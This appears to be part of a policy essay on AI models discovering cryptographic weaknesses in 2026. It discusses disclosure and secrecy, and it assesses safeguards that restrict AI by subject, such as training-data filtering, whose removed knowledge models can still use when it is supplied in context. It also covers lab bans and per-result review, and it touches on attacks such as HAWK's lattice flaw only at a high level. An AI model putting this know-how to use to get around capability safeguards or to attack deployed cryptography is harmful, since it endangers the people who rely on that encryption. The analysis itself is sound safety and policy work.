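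### Silence and rumor in 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic published its attack on HAWK and a new attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither attack affected any system in use. Five months later, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld weaknesses in cryptography that the internet does use. These decisions fit a rule of publishing an attack only while nobody depends on what it breaks.

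Outsiders noticed what was missing, as Flerov had. In October Birch asked why OpenAI's long list of mathematical results contained no cryptography. On November 28, Cook (2026) wrote in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* that the gap was some evidence that laboratories were hiding dangerous results. He also saw a reason for doubt, since breaking a cipher takes a new idea and can't be done by proving a theorem that everyone already believes. The companies confirmed their discoveries a week later. This does not prove that OpenAI left cryptography off the October list to hide it, since the company might not have given its model such problems.

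Keeping even a title secret was difficult. Before Anthropic published its lattice papers, Charles Hoskinson, one of the cryptographers it had briefed, posted a hash of one title so that he could later prove he had known. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. It does not reveal the text, but anyone can use it to check a guess. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Now It Can Be Told* that Michael DeBono used two AI models to try plausible titles until one matched. Experts could infer from the title roughly what the paper had achieved.

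*AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes two weeks of rumors before the papers appeared, including false claims that RSA was broken. Aaronson saw no reason for Anthropic to keep holding the papers back once the rumors began, since they posed no imminent threat. The delay did give independent cryptographers time to check the work. But when a company keeps quiet about both harmless and dangerous results, outsiders may fear the worst or stop listening to warnings.

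A laboratory could make its silence less informative by withholding every cryptographic result, dangerous or not, for the same period, perhaps 90 days. Flerov could not have learned much from a gap in the journals if there had always been one. The delay would slow useful research, and people who knew the results could still hint at them.

### How long the 2026 secrets might last

Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses independently, which strongly suggests that others could too. The two companies had also independently reached results on the Exponential Time Hypothesis and on Valiant's conjecture, where Aaronson thought their techniques looked similar. Independent rediscovery now seems to take days or months, at least between these two laboratories.

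Other groups also have a useful hint, because they know that certain older systems have mathematical weaknesses that AI can find. Groves thought the biggest secret of the bomb was that it worked. Similarly, the companies could not urge people to replace their encryption without revealing that such weaknesses can be found.

Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argues that nobody can assume discoveries of cryptographic weaknesses will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser, a cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports careful disclosure when defenders need time. She opposes slowing the research because, if adversaries will find the weaknesses anyway, defenders are better off finding them first.

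The best argument for withholding the methods is that most defenders don't need them. Replacements for the old systems already exist, and an engineer can install them without knowing how the attack works. Ma reports that on December 2, eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged organizations to switch as soon as possible. Publishing the methods would mainly have helped attackers and the researchers who want to check or improve the work.

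Secrecy still makes defense harder. An organization that can't replace everything at once needs to know which systems are most exposed, but the companies have not named the algorithms. Outside cryptographers can't check whether the replacements avoid the weakness, so they have to trust the companies and the government.

New encryption also can't protect messages that adversaries have already collected, and the NSA warns that they are collecting encrypted communications now (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

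The longer the migration takes, the more likely it is that another group will find one of the weaknesses before it ends. Suppose three other groups each have an independent 20% chance per year of finding a particular weakness. The chance that none of them has found it by the end of June 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI plan to have replaced their own encryption, is about 68%. By the end of 2035, the deadline for the last US federal systems, that chance falls to about 1 in 400.

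These figures are illustrative, and the real chances could be better or worse. Groups that train similar models on similar data may find the same weakness sooner, and somebody could steal or leak the method.

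## Restricting an AI system by subject

Secrecy limits what outsiders learn after an AI has found something. Developers can also act earlier by limiting what the system studies or what people may ask it. A restriction by subject permits or forbids work according to its field, as in "mathematics only" or "no codebreaking".

### Training, questions and answers

Developers can remove a subject from a model's training text. To do this, they have to recognize the subject in hundreds of millions of documents before anyone has used the model. Correcting mistakes is slow because it usually takes more training.

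A restriction on questions, such as confinement to abstract problems, applies later, when people or software check each request and turn away those on a forbidden subject. They have to recognize the field from the wording of the problem, and they may also have to work out why somebody is asking.

Developers can also let the system work freely and decide which answers to release. Reviewers can then examine the result itself, but they need to understand it and know what it could affect. Once the result exists, someone can also leak or steal it.

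A company can combine these restrictions. The strictest box in Yudkowsky's dialogue limited both questions and answers, since people chose the theorems in advance and the box output only a 0 or a 1.

### Does ability stay within a subject?

Restricting an AI system's training to one subject is useful only if the system stays poor at the others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, took a medium-sized language model already trained on general text and trained it further on mathematics problems alone.

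They compared two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions, which here came from a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it attempts the problems itself and receives a reward when its final answer is right. Each figure below is the average score across four tests, out of 100. The middle column shows whichever of the two models trained by imitation was better at mathematics.

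| Tests | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, programming, planning and medicine | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, common sense and following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone also made the model better at other things. Its programming score, for example, rose from 29.7 to 40.6. This suggests that it would be hard to build a system that excels at mathematics but has no other skills.

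Imitation seems closer to what supporters of confinement want, because the model became much worse at conversation and at following instructions. But the losses did not follow any useful boundary. Its programming score fell to 21.9, while its planning score rose from 10.7 to 68.6, the opposite of what someone hoping to keep an AI from making plans would want.

Huan and colleagues found a similar difference between the two methods in more than 20 existing models. Their experiment does not show what would happen to a system trained only on mathematics. Some of the gains may have come from better use of abilities the model had already acquired from general text.

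In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from training data, then trained several small language models on it from scratch. They used a list of key terms to flag suspicious documents, and in one version they used a small AI model to select which flagged documents to remove. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training.

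Filtering worked well within its limits. On one version of the test, the filtered models scored no better than guessing on the removed subject, and their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall. Further training on related text restored the missing knowledge much more slowly than in models given earlier safeguards.

However, the filtered models could still use the missing information when it was supplied, and did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer. The filter had removed facts but left the general ability to read and reason. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of protection. They also see a possible benefit, since a company could supply sensitive material only to users it trusts.

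The same limit would matter for a mathematical AI with access to a library. In Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, Claude began its work on the HAWK signature scheme by extensively reviewing published research. The person supervising it had studied theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

Codebreaking may also be harder to remove from a model's knowledge than biology. Much of biology consists of laboratory findings that a model can't easily work out if it has never read them. Codebreaking uses number theory and algebra that mathematicians need for other purposes. Clifford Cocks found his version of RSA using what he had learned in pure mathematics, so removing every book about codes from his university library would not have stopped him.

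*Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) introduces 191 codebreaking tasks for AI models and places cryptanalysis at the intersection of mathematical reasoning and cybersecurity. Developers who wanted to remove cryptanalysis from an AI system would also have to decide how much of the mathematics to remove.

### Where the record results came from

The best-known mathematical results of 2026 came mostly from general-purpose models. Anthropic's July report lists several from the preceding months. Google researchers used Gemini to settle some of Erdős's problems, OpenAI researchers used GPT on the problem about distances in a plane, and Claude resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when certain algebraic formulas can be run backward. Claude also proved the Riemann hypothesis.

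OpenAI has not released the model behind its 722 October manuscripts, so the model is weaker evidence for either side because outsiders can't test what else it can do.

Anthropic concluded that the abilities that had solved these problems also worked in cryptography. The model that attacked HAWK was a general-purpose one that the company had earlier used to find programming errors.

A narrow system might still do as well. MuZero became excellent at games without learning anything else. But a company that already owns a general model able to prove famous theorems has little commercial reason to build a narrower one.

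### OpenAI's reported instruction

At least one company seems to have tried restricting which questions its AI is used on. On November 30, 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical or algorithmic problems whose solutions might break cryptography.

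The account is based on an internal message that The Information saw. *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI declined to comment. It is unclear how widely the instruction applies within the company.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* reports that Chen also warned in the message that a breakthrough could "melt the internet." Chen said it could do more damage than two serious flaws that researchers had recently used AI to find in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of the web. PHP's developers issued emergency repairs on October 21, but some organizations took their sites offline as attacks increased. A weakness in a cipher's mathematics could be worse because a small software repair might not remove it, and users might have to replace the cipher.

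The instruction reportedly barred OpenAI staff from asking the models cryptographic questions or running their own open-ended research in the area, but it allowed some cryptography work to continue, known only to people who needed to know about it. Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said that they test their models' cryptographic abilities. Both accounts can be true if a small group does the testing and everyone else stays away from the subject.

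Restricting an AI system by subject depends on researchers recognizing beforehand that solving a problem might break cryptography. This is easy for lattice cryptography, which Chen reportedly named. It is much harder for a question like the Exponential Time Hypothesis, whose refutation only later proved useful in theoretical attacks on lattices.

In their joint statement, the companies also promised stronger safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This promise is narrower than a ban on the whole subject. Read literally, it would still allow work on a candidate like HAWK, which nobody had yet deployed.

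### Testing two rules on old results

A rough historical test of subject rules is to imagine a reviewer applying "mathematics and theory only" or "nothing on codes or weapons" to five results that later mattered. The reviewer sees only each problem as someone might have stated it at the time.

| Result | The problem | "Mathematics and theory only" | "Nothing on codes or weapons" |
|---|---|---|---|
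| Kalman filter, 1960 | What is the best estimate of a changing quantity from imperfect measurements? | Allows it | Allows it |
| Ufimtsev's theory, 1962 | How do waves scatter from an object with edges? | Allows it | Allows it |
| RSA, 1977 | Which function is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret? | Allows it | Stops it if the reviewer knows the purpose |
| Shor's algorithm, 1994 | How quickly can a quantum computer factor a number? | Allows it | Probably stops it |
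| Kani's theorem, 1997 | How many curves of a certain family are there? | Allows it | Allows it |

A rule limiting an AI to "mathematics and theory only" might have been useful for keeping it away from bank accounts and laboratory equipment, but it would not have protected against any of these five ideas.

A rule against work on codes or weapons would have stopped at most two of these cases, and the decision on both would have depended on what the reviewer knew. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman said openly that they wanted an encryption scheme, while Patterson gave Cocks the same problem in purely mathematical terms. By 1994, any cryptographer would have seen why factoring mattered, but few people would have in 1970.

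The rule would have missed Kalman, Ufimtsev and Kani. Checking who was paying for the research might have caught Kalman but not Kani.

Stopping the other two results might also have been a mistake. RSA gave businesses and private citizens protection that governments already had. Shor's algorithm gave defenders decades to prepare for code-breaking quantum computers, which still don't exist. If it had been stopped, someone else might have found it later, perhaps in secret or when those computers were closer. An intelligence agency that wanted to read foreign traffic would have judged these cases differently, so even with hindsight people would disagree about which decisions were errors.

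A wider rule would block more strategically important results, but also more useful work. A rule that blocked Kani's theorem would have to cover elliptic curves, which mathematicians also needed for the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A rule that blocked Ufimtsev's work would have to cover the scattering of waves, so people could not use the AI to design antennas.

O'Brien and colleagues faced the same choice with their filter and preferred to remove too much. In the last phase of training, their list of key terms flagged 9.36% of the documents. A second AI model then read the flagged documents and cleared nearly half of them, which the list alone would have removed.

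The table can't show how much harmless work each rule would have stopped, because all five results became important. A fair test would also include thousands of forgotten papers from the same years. The second rule would have stopped many of those on codes, including papers meant to make codes stronger.

### Whether laboratories should look for weaknesses

Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models on cryptography to learn what a model can do before they release it, and to find weaknesses early enough to give defenders time to act. A company that forbade the subject would lose both benefits, and if it released the model anyway, its customers might be the first to discover what it can do in cryptography.

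HAWK is the clearest example of the benefit. Experts had examined the scheme for two years before Claude found the flaw in about 60 hours. The attack reduced the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The designers withdrew HAWK while it was still a candidate. If nobody had been allowed to look, the flaw might not have been found until companies had installed the scheme in millions of devices. Anthropic estimated that the discovery cost about $100,000, an amount many governments and some criminal groups could afford.

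Goldwasser argues for this kind of testing in general. She thinks people should trust a cipher because it has withstood serious attempts to break it, and that a lack of known attacks is not enough. The companies cite her in their statement. They also have their own interest in such testing, since they want to keep developing the models that make these discoveries.

A ban inside one company would also leave other people free to continue. Free Press Journal points out that OpenAI has released some models that anyone can download and run. An outside researcher who finds a weakness with one of them can report it privately or post it online, in which case OpenAI's staff might learn of it at the same time as everyone else.

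Graham Lovelace, a critic writing on Substack, asks why the companies were trying to break secure systems, and objects that governments, businesses and the public now have to deal with the consequences. The companies discovered existing weaknesses and built models that may find more. Most of the people who must pay to replace their encryption had no say in the companies' decision.

The best argument for a ban is that finding a weakness creates a secret that can be stolen. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails as becoming the private property of two laboratories and the officials they consult. A foreign agency therefore knows where to look for it. Such agencies have obtained secrets before, including the Enigma documents and information about the atomic bomb.

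The companies say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They need to protect both, because a thief who copied only a model might be able to use it to find the same weaknesses again.

A made-up example shows when the risk is worth taking. Suppose that defenders need three years to replace a cipher once somebody warns them:

- If no laboratory looks and an enemy finds the weakness in year 5, defenders are exposed until year 8, even if they notice at once. That is three years.
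- If a laboratory finds it now and warns them, they finish in year 3. If a spy steals the method after one year, they are exposed for two years. If nobody steals it, they are not exposed at all.

Looking for the weakness is better here, even if theft is certain. But if no enemy would have found it for 30 years and users were going to replace the cipher within 10, a ban would have done them no harm, while looking would still have exposed them for up to two years.

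The example leaves out old messages that an enemy has recorded, which add to the damage in every case. It also assumes that defenders act on the warning. If they ignored it for five years, theft would do more harm and the discovery would do less good.

The value of a ban depends mainly on how soon somebody else would find the same thing. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, so a ban at one of them would probably not have kept the knowledge from emerging for long. The case for leaving alone a cipher that few people study is stronger if its users already plan to replace it.

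### Reviewing each result instead

Developers could judge each result by the systems it affects, regardless of its subject. A reviewer would ask whether the result is correct, which systems in use depend on any assumption it undermines, how much an attack would cost, and who could repair the damage.

Anthropic has handled its cryptographic results in much this way, with different outcomes. It told HAWK's designers about their flaw a month before publishing it, showed the lattice papers to outside cryptographers first, and is withholding its methods for the weaknesses it confirmed in December. All three are cryptanalysis, so a ban on that subject would have treated them alike.

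Outside reviewers can help. Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that, amid online rumors of AI breakthroughs in codebreaking, researchers had formed the group that assessed the lattice papers.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group also asked AI laboratories to share what they had tried without success, which systems had resisted, and how much effort they had spent on each. Failed attacks help defenders choose a replacement, but a laboratory that forbids codebreaking can't supply this evidence.

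Reviewing results mainly requires experts' time. Anthropic could check the HAWK attack by running it to see whether it recovered the key. Nobody could do that with the attack on weakened AES, which required far too much computation. Claude found it in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. They weren't cryptographers and spent several hundred hours learning enough to judge it. Anthropic expects people to become the bottleneck as models produce more research.

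One researcher would need about 120 years to review the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October, at two months each. Most would take much less time, since a proof checker can confirm many of the proofs and a reviewer could quickly set aside a paper on, say, stacking spheres. But a reviewer who sets papers aside by topic is again restricting by subject, and would probably have set aside Kani's theorem.

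A careful review in 1997 would not have caught it either, because SIDH did not exist yet. Somebody would have had to check the later design against old mathematics, as Claude did with HAWK. Claude found a kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice that earlier researchers had proved would allow an attack, though they had not shown that anyone could find it.

Finding the right reviewer can also be hard. An AI company can ask cryptographers to examine an attack on a cipher, but for a new theorem about waves, like Ufimtsev's, it would first have to work out which engineers to ask.
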